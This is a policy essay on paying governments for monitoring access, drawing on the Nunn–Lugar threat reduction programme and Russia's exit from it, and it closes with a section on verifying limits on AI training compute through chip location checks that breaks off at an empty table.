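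These deals were also easier to reach because the host could spare what it gave up. Russia had more HEU than it needed, Kazakhstan did not want its uranium, and Ukraine could not use its warheads. North Korea lost little secrecy by opening an empty tunnel. These cases are weak evidence that a government will sell access to something it values and wants to hide. Russia's refusal to open its dismantlement plants suggests that a government may refuse even a much larger sum for such access.

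### Does payment reward holding out?

A government that sees another being paid may delay its own cooperation, or create a new problem and offer to solve it. Ukraine's experience partly supports this worry. Ukraine gave up its tactical weapons without payment, but held back the strategic ones and received fuel in exchange for them.

But the lesson for its neighbours was less clear. The Trilateral Statement also recognised that Kazakhstan and Belarus should be compensated for the uranium in their warheads, so they were not penalised for being easier to deal with. Few other countries could imitate it, because a country that had not inherited warheads could not acquire a large arsenal to sell.

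Russia could have enriched more uranium, but the purchase gave it little reason to. The quantity was fixed at 500 tons, and Russia already had more than twice that. The price was based on the value of reactor fuel, not on what a buyer might pay to keep a bomb off the market. Enriching 30 tons of new uranium to weapons grade would take about 5.8 million SWU if the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235. Including the blendstock, Russia would have used nearly 10 million SWU to make the fuel and been paid for 5.5 million.

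Kumchang-ri is more troubling because a tunnel is much cheaper to dig than a uranium stockpile is to produce, and a government can make a tunnel look suspicious by refusing to explain it. If each refusal brought food, North Korea would have had a reason to dig more tunnels. There is no good evidence that it dug this one to get food, and no series of paid visits to other tunnels followed. But relations broke down in 2002 over a suspected uranium enrichment programme, too early to show whether North Korea would have tried it again.

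## When should a payment be enough to win consent to monitoring?

A payment should be enough when it covers what the host loses by being monitored and is less than the access is worth to the payer. A simple model makes this easier to apply, whether the site holds warheads or computer chips. The model's numbers are invented for illustration, and in practice a government could only guess at most of the real values.

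### A price both sides could accept

The host accepts if *wP* + *B* ≥ *S* + *D*, and the payer makes the offer if *V* ≥ *P*(1 + *f*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | The payment | To be worked out |
| *w* | How much the host values each dollar | 1 |
| *B* | The host's own gain from the project, such as a safer store | 20 |
| *S* | The security cost to the host of being seen | 50 |
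| *D* | The domestic political cost to the host | 10 |
| *V* | The value of the access to the payer | 100 |
| *f* | The harm to the payer, per dollar paid, from money the host can now spend on other things | 0.3 |

The host therefore needs at least (*S* + *D* − *B*) / *w*, which is 40. The payer will pay at most *V* / (1 + *f*), which is about 77. Any payment between 40 and 77 leaves both better off than no deal. The model does not predict where in that range they would settle, and a host that loses little by waiting may hold out for the top of it.

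Now suppose the host is richer and values each dollar at only 0.4. Its minimum rises to 100 while the payer's maximum stays at 77, so no payment would satisfy both. Even if the payment freed no money for other uses, the payer's maximum would only just reach the host's minimum of 100.

The payer could ask to see less, which makes most sense when the host does not need the money. If less intrusive monitoring cut the security cost to 30 and the value of the access to 70, a narrow range would return, from 50 to about 54. With the poorer host, the same change would have shrunk the range slightly, from a width of 37 to 34.

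The host's gain from the project counts only if refusing the monitoring would mean losing the project. At Mayak, Russia could expect to get its plutonium store whether or not it accepted monitoring. If the host in the first example could expect the same, the minimum it would accept would rise from 40 to 60.

The model also treats the host country as a single decision-maker. In Russia, the ministry that had to grant access did not always gain from the aid, and much of the money went to American contractors. A payment can therefore be worth little to the official who controls access, even if the country badly needs money.

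### Why being watched can be dangerous

The security cost is the largest item on the host's side of the example, and Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) explains why it can be so high. Rivals that arm against each other spend heavily to reach an outcome they could have negotiated for nothing. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse them because inspectors who can spot cheating may also learn how to attack the site.

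In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. The monitoring state can respond to a threat by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

1. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive.
2. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

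A reward can help with the first requirement. The monitoring state offers the other side something for complying and takes it away if it detects cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *R* is the reward. *G* is what the cheat gains if it succeeds rather than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The cheat also loses the reward if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious.

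With λ = 0.1, *G* = 200 and *k* = 6 (again invented values), the reward must be worth at least 50 if monitors have a 20% chance of detecting an attempt, and at least 22 if they have a 60% chance. So a government can, within limits, make up for less inspection by paying more.

A side payment helps much less with the second requirement. Suppose that keeping the peace is worth 100 to the two states together. After the inspections, the monitoring state could get 45 by attacking, and the host could get 40 by shutting the inspectors out and arming. Peace will hold if the monitoring state gets at least 45 from it and the host at least 40, and a side payment can produce such a split. But if the inspections reveal enough to make an attack worth 65, the two states would need at least 105 from peace, and a side payment only changes how they divide the 100. A larger payment to the host would make an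 attack more tempting, because the monitoring state would get less from keeping the peace.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections gave away no military advantage, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They assume that enough inspectors could find anything, which other scholars dispute. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which established that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But the group worked in a country that the United States had already invaded and occupied, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could do under a government still in power.

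They also note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important their cases are, but it does not mean that fear of inspectors caused all of that spending.

### When can money make up for the danger?

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest case where payment could not win consent to monitoring. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons, but it was also secretly helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security.

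Iraq had much to gain from satisfying the inspectors, including an end to sanctions. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it still obstructed visits to Saddam's palaces and the security office. A larger reward would probably not have changed this, because Saddam could not have enjoyed it if he were overthrown. Officials in Washington took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Any government that offers to pay for access faces the same difficulty, because a host that refuses a generous offer may be cheating or may just be afraid.

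Britain had a different worry in 1932, when the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how depleted Britain's stocks of war material were. France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Money could in principle have replenished the stocks, but starting an arms limitation agreement by paying Britain to buy more arms would have been at odds with the agreement's purpose.

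Some objections to monitoring are easier to overcome with a payment. In the 1980s Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections of intermediate-range missiles mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In the model, such embarrassment falls under domestic politics, and a payment might make up for it. But in the missile talks, what helped was changing the inspections themselves. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. It settled for continuous monitoring at one production plant, with a sensor that did not reveal the design of permitted missiles.

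Money is therefore most useful when the host can spend it on limiting the damage from inspections, for example by moving secret work to another building or putting up screens before the inspectors arrive. It helps least when the danger is what the payer might do later, because the payer cannot prove that it will not use what it has seen. The payer may even want access partly to gather intelligence. The information it values most would then be what the host most fears giving away, so a very high offer could make the host more suspicious.

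If no payment can make up for the danger, the remaining option is to reduce what the payer's own people see. Coe and Vaynman suggest using inspectors from a third party, who would report only whether the host was complying. The host would have to believe that its rival had not infiltrated the inspectors, which is harder after Iraq. Governments can also agree to limit things they can watch from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked without inspections because battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could count them.

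Russia in the 1990s and 2000s was somewhere between these cases. The Arms Control Association's *Consolidating Threat Reduction* lists fear of intelligence collection and resentment of NATO's nuclear weapons among the most formidable obstacles to American access and to moving Russian warheads to fewer sites. More money would not have removed the fear or the resentment, which is consistent with Russia's refusal of American funding for a plutonium recasting plant.

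### Did the aid free money for Russian weapons?

In the mid-1990s, members of Congress concentrated on the harm labelled *f* in the model. Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, made their strongest case on 15 May 1996 (Congressional Record, 1996), arguing that each American dollar freed a Russian dollar for other uses. He said that Russia had found $5 billion for its war in Chechnya and $2 billion for new submarines, so it could also find the $200 million a year that, by his account, the United States was providing to dismantle old missiles.

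Duncan Hunter, a California Republican, added that both countries had promised in START to cut their weapons at their own expense. He compared Russia to a neighbour who asks for help with the cost of disarming. Helping would make sense if the neighbour was short of money, but not if he spent the savings on new weapons.

This argument does not depend on anyone stealing or misusing the aid, so no audit of the equipment could settle it.

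Critics outside Congress made similar arguments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged Congress to end the funding, saying that the programme had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for the war in Chechnya and for modernisation. In *The Defense Budget for Defense*, Spring (1995) of the conservative Heritage Foundation cited GAO's finding that some scientists on American grants still spent part of the week on weapons work. The grants might therefore have been supplementing the pay of weapons designers.

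Spring also wanted Congress to spend the programme's $365 million on keeping open the option to buy more B-2 bombers. That is a separate complaint, because the bombers the United States could have bought are part of the cost of the payment, not harm done by what Russia did with its savings. Spring accepted that there was a strong argument for a well-run dismantlement programme, as long as the money came from the foreign aid budget.

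Supporters often replied that the aid went to American companies, not the Russian government. This was largely true but did not answer the objection, because if an American company scraps a missile that Russia was about to scrap, Russia saves the cost of doing so no matter who is paid.

John Murtha, a Pennsylvania Democrat, replied more convincingly that the Russians would simply not dismantle the weapons if they had to use their own money. Ashton Carter, whose briefing had helped to launch the programme in 1991, made the same argument in September 1996, when he was an assistant secretary of defence. In a letter responding to Waller's attack on the aid in *Reader's Digest*, he wrote that countries in such financial trouble would most likely not put dismantling old weapons ahead of modernising their forces. *Delay, postpone, obfuscate, derail* (Waller, 1997) reprints the letter. If Russia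 would not have funded the work itself, aid for that work frees no Russian money to spend elsewhere.

The disagreement is about how much of the work Russia would have paid for anyway. If it would have paid for 60%, and each dollar it saved did 50 cents' worth of harm to the United States, then *f* is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, as in the example. If Russia would have paid for only 10%, *f* falls to 0.05 and the most the payer should offer rises from 77 to about 95.

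Neither side seems to have measured this share. The Congressional Research Service's November 2003 review, *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, describes both positions but gives no estimate of the money freed. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Critics could point out that Russia had eliminated many of the weapons covered by START before it received much American help. The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia probably had the resources to comply with the treaty unaided, and claimed only that the aid made the cuts faster and safer. But Russia might not have chosen to spend those resources on compliance, especially as its budget shrank. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, told the House that Russian defence spending had fallen to less than a fifth of its 1988 peak.

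The timing of the spending also weakens the critics' argument, at least for the early years. After three years the United States had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion Congress had provided, roughly $120 million. Russia sent its army into Chechnya in December 1994, so the aid can have freed very little money for the start of that war. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found in June 1995 that the aid delivered so far had generally had a limited material impact on destroying weapons. That finding reflected badly on the programme, but it also implies that the aid had not saved Russia much money on dismantling.

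The harm was also limited, according to Solomon's own figures. Even if all of the $200 million a year had gone to the war in Chechnya, it would have covered 4% of the $5 billion he said the war had cost. A critic could fairly answer that the United States should not have paid for even 4% of the war.

Murtha's reply is probably right about much of the programme, but it is stronger for work such as fencing a pathogen collection than for scrapping missiles that START covered. A payer can learn something from what the host was doing before anyone offered to help.

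Paying in equipment and services reduces the harm from freed money, but it can also make the offer less attractive. Suppose the host values a dollar's worth of American cranes and consultants at 60 cents, and *f* falls to 0.1. The range then runs from 67 to 91, a width of 24 compared with 37 for cash, so agreement is harder to reach. In the uranium purchase, by contrast, the United States bought access with cash that Russia could spend as it liked.

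### Would tougher conditions have helped?

Solomon wanted to stop the aid to Russia and Belarus until the President certified that Russia had met ten conditions, including that it had stopped modernising its nuclear weapons and sharing intelligence with Cuba. The year before, the House had approved a narrower condition, voting 244 to 180 to cut off the aid unless the President could certify that Russia had no offensive biological weapons programme (The Moscow Times, *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut*).

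In the model, conditions like these raise the host's costs without raising the payment. In the first example, if new demands cost the host more than 37, no price would be acceptable to both sides. Opponents of the amendment made a similar argument. Ron Dellums, a California Democrat, told the House that no President could certify some of the conditions, so the amendment would end the programme. Others argued that about $400 million a year was too little to change Russia's wider policies, and that Russia would probably give up the aid and keep its old missiles. Congress left Solomon's conditions out of the final law.

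The opponents were probably right about the bargain. Hunter and Solomon could still say that losing the deal was better than keeping it if the freed money did enough harm. In the example, the United States would have to suffer at least $1.50 of harm for every dollar it paid, even at the lowest price the host would accept.

### Who goes first?

Even at a price that suits both sides, one of them has to act first, and the other can then break the deal. The host can take the money and refuse access, or the payer can inspect the site and then refuse to pay. In the second case, the host cannot take back what the payer has learned.

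Both kinds of risk arose under Nunn–Lugar. The United States paid for the rocket fuel plants before learning that the fuel was gone. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took the opposite risk by giving up their warheads when most of the promised projects were at an early stage and the Pentagon had therefore spent little of the money. They would have had good reason to hold back, because Washington was not a reliable payer. By the end of 1994 the Pentagon's authority to spend $329 million of the first $1.2 billion had lapsed.

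Paying in stages reduces the payer's possible loss. Suppose the two governments agree on a payment of 60, split into six instalments of 10, each followed by a sixth of the inspections. If the host takes an instalment and then refuses the next visit, the payer loses 10 rather than 60.

The host may not be as well protected, because some visits can reveal more than others. Suppose the first visit does 30 of the 50 units of damage to the host's security. If the payer then stops paying, the host has received 10 and lost 30. A first instalment of 30 would protect the host, but the payer would be risking three times as much. The host could open its least sensitive sites first, but that leaves the most valuable visits until the end, when the payer will need a large sum left to offer or have to settle for less access.

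In the last stage, the host has no financial reason to allow the final visit once it has received the final instalment. A payer that expects this will hold back that instalment, and a host that expects the payer to do so has less reason to cooperate in the stage before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so it could prevent the deal from starting. Governments do not usually reason that far back, because they have other business with each other and care about their reputations.

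An arrangement with no fixed end has no known last stage, so the prospect of future rewards can discourage cheating today, as it does in Coe and Vaynman's model. Suppose the arrangement is worth 4 a year more to the host than ending it would be, and the host values each year at 90% of the year before. Its future benefits are then worth 4 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 36, so the host would not cheat for a one-time gain smaller than 36. But if the host thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that the payer will stop, the 90% becomes 60% and the future benefits are worth only 6. Nunn–Lugar depended on Congress approving the money every year, which gave recipients a reason to doubt that it would continue.

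The two governments could also ask a third party to hold the money until the inspectors had finished. This would protect the host against non-payment and the payer against paying for inspections that never took place, but it would not protect the host's secrets, because the inspectors would already have seen them.

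## Why did Russia end the arrangement?

Russia's defence ministry left the programme when the umbrella agreement expired in June 2013, and in December 2014 Russia refused further American help at most sites belonging to Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. By then Russia could pay for the work itself, so it had less reason to put up with the liability terms, the American visitors and the embarrassment of needing help. The quarrel over Ukraine ended most of the remaining cooperation, and the United States made some of those cuts.

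### Moscow refuses to renew

The umbrella agreement had nearly lapsed once before. In the years before 2006, Russian officials complained that its terms favoured Washington and that the liability clause would excuse even deliberate damage, which an American official disputed. The two governments extended it on 16 June 2006, the day before it was due to expire, according to the Arms Control Association.

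In July 2012 the Obama administration opened talks on another extension. Senator Lugar visited Russia that August and said afterwards that the American draft was virtually identical to the existing agreement (Collina, *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain*). Lugar expected trouble because the draft did not address liability.

On 10 October Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the Americans knew Russia did not want another extension. The foreign ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework". The newspaper Kommersant, as summarised by the news agency TASS, quoted a Russian diplomat who called the agreement "discriminatory" and said it ignored how much Russia had changed since the 1990s. Kommersant also reported Russian fears that the United States was learning too much about the country's weapons. A State Department source said Washington was ready to discuss a less one-sided agreement,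 perhaps with shared costs, but there was too little time to draft one before the old agreement expired.

Lugar said Russian officials had told him they wanted to amend the programme, not end it. He was partly right. Talks continued into 2013, but managers delayed or halted many projects while they waited for the result. In March the Pentagon warned Congress that it would have to start closing projects unless a new agreement gave it adequate legal protection.

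### What the 2013 framework kept

On 14 June 2013, three days before the umbrella agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower replacement. It placed the remaining work under a 2003 agreement that European countries already used to help Russia with nuclear waste and spent fuel.

Under the U.S. State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013), the United States would keep helping to secure nuclear material, detect smuggling, convert research reactors to low-enriched uranium and dismantle submarines. Russia would finish destroying its ballistic missiles and chemical weapons at its own expense, and take full responsibility for protecting its warheads. Rosatom was a party to the new arrangement, but the defence ministry and the industry ministry, which handled chemical weapons, were not.

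Russia also won a change on liability. Horner and Collina explain in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that Russia could now notify the United States of a claim against the US government, its employees or its contractors. If the two sides could not reach an understanding within 90 days, Russia could go to court.

American officials presented this as a more equal partnership. Thomas Moore, a former member of Lugar's staff, said the joint effort "was going to end sometime, and now it has". His description fits the Pentagon's work better than the Energy Department's, because the department still expected many of its projects with Rosatom to run until 2018.

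### Both governments cut back in 2014

In September 2013 the Energy Department and Rosatom signed an agreement on joint nuclear research. According to The New Republic, the agreement gave Russian scientists access to the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories and allowed American government scientists to visit highly sensitive Russian sites.

Russia annexed Crimea the following March. In April the Energy Department barred Russian scientists from its laboratories and refused to let American government scientists attend meetings in Russia, which froze the new agreement.

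The House of Representatives then passed a defence bill that would have blocked money for most of the remaining work until the administration certified that Russian forces had left Ukraine and that Russia was complying with two arms control treaties. The administration objected that cooperation with Russia was essential for preventing nuclear terrorism. Congress left the certification requirements out of the final law, as it had done with Solomon's conditions in 1996.

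Russia was also pulling back. On 5 November its foreign ministry said it would not help prepare the next international summit on nuclear security (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*). Russia then said it would start no new projects on its territory "in the current environment".

In December, Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security work in Russia. It also barred the Pentagon from funding Cooperative Threat Reduction there after fiscal year 2015 without specific authorisation. President Obama signed the spending bill on 16 December. The same day, American and Russian officials signed a three-page agreement ending most of the work, according to a Boston Globe report summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015).

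Russia's refusal mattered more than Congress's funding cut. The Energy Department still had roughly $100 million from earlier budgets and could have continued for another year if Russia had agreed (Reif, 2015, *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia*). Russia had also ruled out new projects before Congress voted.

### Could Russia pay for itself?

Washington had complained since at least 2001 that Russia was leaving it to pay for work that should have been a Russian priority too. A column in the Los Angeles Times (2001) described a dispute over closing the three Russian reactors that still made plutonium. Closing them meant building fossil-fuel plants to replace the heat and power they supplied. One Bush administration official asked why the United States should build power plants in Russia when it did not build enough at home.

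The Russian economy was then growing by 5% a year, so the complaint had some merit. But Russia was still much poorer than the United States. The columnist quoted a Russian colleague who said that America's $40 billion in emergency spending after the 11 September attacks was nearly double Russia's defence budget.

The columnist proposed a debt-for-security swap as a compromise. The United States would forgive some Soviet-era debt, and Russia would fund nonproliferation projects in roubles. The two countries would firmly agree on the projects and their timing. A swap might have caused less resentment than aid, because Russia would have been running and funding its own projects. But it would not have guaranteed access unless the terms required it, and once the debt was forgiven, the United States would have had no more debt relief to withhold.

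Congress also wanted Russia to take over the security systems for its nuclear material. According to the National Academies, a defence act for 2003 required the United States to transfer them to "sole Russian Federation support" by 1 January 2013. Ending American funding was therefore partly an American goal, although Washington had hoped for a more orderly handover.

### Which explanation fits best?

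Russia could afford to refuse American money because its finances had recovered, but this does not explain why it dropped some projects before others. Rosatom went on taking the money for 18 months after the defence ministry had stopped.

The liability terms were a real grievance but probably not decisive. Russia had accepted them through two extensions, and the defence ministry left even though the 2013 framework changed them.

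Secrecy is a better explanation for the defence ministry's departure. Russian commanders had long complained that the programme gave the United States too much access to weapons sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia says no to US-funded disarmament effort*. Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member who worked on chemical weapons, thought Russia had decided the "meager funds" were not worth the intrusion.

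Secrecy explains the end of the chemical weapons work less well, because international inspectors were already visiting those sites. The State Department said these projects were winding down anyway. Walker thought the job was unfinished and hoped the two governments could still agree to complete the destruction plants at Shchuch'ye and Kizner.

It is harder to test how much Russian officials disliked receiving aid, since officials can cite wounded pride to hide other motives. But the complaint came up repeatedly. The author David Hoffman told Collina that a "pent-up sense of being dependent" had finally surfaced. In January 2015 Matthew Bunn told PRI (2015) that, with relations so bad, it was no longer politically sustainable in Russia to say that the country was weak and needed American help to manage its nuclear material.

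The quarrel over Ukraine best explains the refusal in 2014. Rosatom's sites were no more secret than they had been in 2013, and it had already obtained new liability terms. Rosatom blamed Washington for cutting off cooperation on nuclear energy and science, according to the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*. That account was self-serving, since Russia had refused the security work, but the American freeze had removed something Rosatom wanted. The research agreement had offered access in both directions and treated the Russians as fellow scientists, whereas after April 2014 the United States was offering mainly aid.

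Even then, Russia continued to take back highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had supplied to other countries. By autumn 2014, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency had returned more than 2,100 kg from 14 countries, according to *Future of Some U.S.-Russia Work in Doubt* (Reif and Davenport, 2014). In this work Russia was helping to solve someone else's problem, and it did not have to open its weapons sites to Americans. Russia's decision to continue therefore fits both resentment of aid and fear of spying, and does not show which mattered more.

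### What ended and what lasted

The United States lost most of its access when the funding ended. From 2015 it could no longer fund work in Russia's nuclear weapons complex, at Russia's plants for processing nuclear material in bulk, or at most other sites with large amounts of weapons-usable material. Bunn lists these losses in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. Americans could still work at a handful of sites outside the control of Rosatom and the defence ministry, including the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which had hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

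The security improvements depended on further access in a way that the destruction of missiles, submarines and bombers did not, because fences, sensors and accounting systems need repair and trained staff. The two countries had finished major upgrades at warhead and naval fuel sites before the defence ministry left, but planned work on training, testing and maintenance never took place. Eight Rosatom sites still had unfinished upgrades when cooperation ended, according to Arms Control Today's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). An Energy Department spokesman said Russia would pay for the remaining work itself.

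There was reason to doubt that Russia would maintain the systems to the same standard. In a 2013 report to Congress cited by The New Republic, the Pentagon warned that the two countries had not settled how to sustain the upgrades. Russia was less than 20% of the way to taking over on four of the eight measures used to track the handover, including assessing each site's vulnerabilities and tracking changes to its security systems. Congress's deadline had already arrived. An Energy Department advisory study concluded that the work would fall short of the necessary standards unless the United States kept investing.

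Both assessments date from before Russia took over completely, so they are evidence of a risk but do not show that the systems later decayed. Bunn judged in 2015 that security was still dramatically better than in the 1990s. He worried more about insiders, having been told that a $100 bribe would get someone into one nuclear site. Without regular visits, American officials also lost their best way to check whether Russia kept its promise.

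Bunn writes that friendships between Russian and American scientists and engineers had often given the two governments a back channel for solving problems. Russian specialists had also helped the Americans directly. In the 1990s they found a bug in American accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records. But scientists who could not visit each other's laboratories had fewer chances to maintain these relationships.

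### The end of the plutonium agreement

A separate agreement on plutonium outlasted the 2014 break but later collapsed over the wider dispute between Russia and the United States. In 2000 the two countries had each promised to dispose of 34 metric tons of plutonium it no longer needed for weapons. A 2010 protocol allowed Russia to burn its plutonium in fast-neutron reactors, while the United States would turn its own into fuel for ordinary power reactors.

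The United States promised $400 million towards the Russian programme, and Russia said it would spend about $2.5 billion. The American money was to help adapt Russian plants and reactors. It was also to pay for monitoring and inspection at the plants, according to *U.S. contribution to Russia's plutonium disposition program* (2010), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.

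Washington could spend up to $300 million on development and construction. It reserved at least $100 million to be paid at a fixed rate per ton once disposal began. Spread over 34 tons, $100 million would be about $2.9 million a ton. Unlike the money for the Mayak store, this part of the payment depended on results, but it was small compared with Russia's own costs.

The United States then gave up on a plant in South Carolina that would have turned the plutonium into fuel, and decided to dilute the material and bury it in New Mexico. Under the U.S. State Department's *Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2010), both sides had to irradiate the plutonium in reactors unless they agreed in writing to another method, and Russia had not agreed to dilution.

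President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016. Disposal was supposed to begin in 2018, so none of the payments per ton had fallen due. The State Department called the suspension "a big mistake" and said it wanted the cooperation to continue, RFE/RL reported. A defender of the burial plan argued that the United States would find it difficult to recover the plutonium and that others would notice if it tried, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 39*. This was a reasonable technical defence, but Russia had not consented to the plan.

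Russia's demands went far beyond the disposal method. It would resume the agreement only on terms the United States was unlikely to accept: a reduction in US military infrastructure in countries that had joined NATO since September 2000, an end to sanctions, and compensation for the damage the sanctions had caused.

On 27 October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement. The official reasons, reported in Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025), were sanctions, American support for Ukraine, NATO expansion, US forces in Eastern Europe and the change of disposal method. When the lower house of parliament approved the withdrawal earlier that month, the State Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration did not immediately respond to questions from Nuclear News, according to its article *Russia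 withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025).

The withdrawal may have changed little in practice. When Putin suspended the agreement in 2016, he also decreed that Russia would not use the plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose. According to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), that pledge appears to remain in force. IPFM also argues that the agreement never took effect because Russia did not officially publish its ratification law. Interfax, however, says it took effect in July 2011. The pledge alone gives the United States no right to inspect the plutonium.

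American money did not keep Russia in the deal, but there is no sign that a funding dispute ended it. Russia's clearest legal complaint was that Washington had changed its side of the deal without permission. A government that pays for monitoring also has to keep its other promises if it wants the arrangement to last.

### Russia's accusations over laboratories in Ukraine

The Pentagon's biological work in Ukraine became a source of conflict even though Russia was not the recipient. Since 2005 the programme had helped Ukrainian laboratories detect and diagnose dangerous diseases and handle the pathogens safely. In 2014 Russia seized two Ukrainian-owned laboratories that the programme had upgraded and has since denied Ukraine access to them.

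Russia later accused Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons programme with American support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called this a deliberate misinterpretation of work on laboratory safety. The assistance programme had also operated in Russian government laboratories until 2014, so Moscow had good reason to know what the work normally involved.

A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens for public health may still look suspicious to an outsider, and an audit of its American equipment could not show whether the suspicion was justified. The accusations also gave other governments reason to worry that they might face the same charge if they accepted American help.

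### The programme without Russia

By 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much on threat reduction outside the former Soviet Union as inside it. The budget then fell from $581.5 million in fiscal year 2014 to $358.5 million in fiscal year 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, largely because the missile and chemical weapons projects in Russia had ended.

By 2022 the programme was mainly helping other governments handle dangerous pathogens and catch smugglers. It had biological projects in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and was also improving border and maritime security in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Occasionally it helped destroy chemical weapons. After Syria agreed in 2013 to give up its stockpile, the United States helped destroy the chemicals outside the country, so no one had to build and guard a destruction plant there during the civil war.

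## What could be offered in exchange for monitoring AI computing?

A government that wanted to monitor a rival's AI computing could offer to pay for the monitoring, sell chips to the rival, or share some of its own technology. There is no well-known proposal for a Nunn–Lugar programme for AI. The closest proposals were written for other purposes, such as stopping chip smuggling or preventing a dangerous race, so any comparison with Nunn–Lugar has to be inferred from them.

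### What would the monitor need to see?

Developers use AI chips either to train new models or to run finished ones (inference). A monitor would want to know where the chips are, whether a data centre is using them for training, and how large the training job is.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what a strict agreement led by the United States and China might require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They measure a training job by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Their agreement would ban jobs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit is low enough to ban a training job the size of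 the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which by their figures took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A developer with 10,000 H200s, powerful chips made by the American company Nvidia, could break this limit in just under three days. Each chip can plausibly do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so together they would do 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^24 in 250,000 seconds.

CTR allowed at most three audits a year, each with a month's notice. Under those limits, a team could count every chip and still miss a training job. The monitor would need equipment that runs continuously, like the American detectors on the pipes at Novouralsk.

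Some of the monitoring would not need the host's consent. Scher and colleagues would look for chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers, as well as mandatory reporting and inspections of suspect sites. It is much harder to learn from outside what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a comparison with financial regulation, which works through banks. A company that owns its chips can run a job without an intermediary, so no one else has a record of it.

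The host might therefore have to open its servers as well as its buildings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system that would confirm how much computing went into training a model, the model's type and size, whether the developer had finished its safety tests, and what limits it had set on the model's use. Much of this could be a commercial or military secret, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. A host would probably prefer something like the information barriers that scientists developed for warheads, with equipment that would report only whether a job was above the limit.

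### How to find a chip by timing a signal

Checking a chip's location is easier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, describes a method that times a signal:

1. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip replies, using a secret key to identify itself.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 150 km from the server. Checks from several servers narrow the area, and the fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make the reply arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen therefore could not appear to be near a server in Singapore unless someone had copied the chip's key.

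An area 50 miles across can contain many data centres, and the method does not show what the chip is doing. The method would help catch smugglers but could not enforce a limit on training.

The clearest published estimates of cost and time also concern location. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals were cheaper than site inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The action fund says a software update would be enough, without changing the chips.

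Deadlines in American legislation give a rough idea of how long the engineering would take. An early version of the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips, required location checks within 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Officials could then have required stronger measures, such as protection against tampering, within two years. A later version allowed a year for the basic checks. These deadlines are weak evidence because they are political and lobbying may have affected them. Monitoring what the chips compute would take longer and cost more, but there is no agreed figure for either.

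### What each offer would give the rival

| Offer | What the host gains | How it could strengthen the rival | Could the payer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
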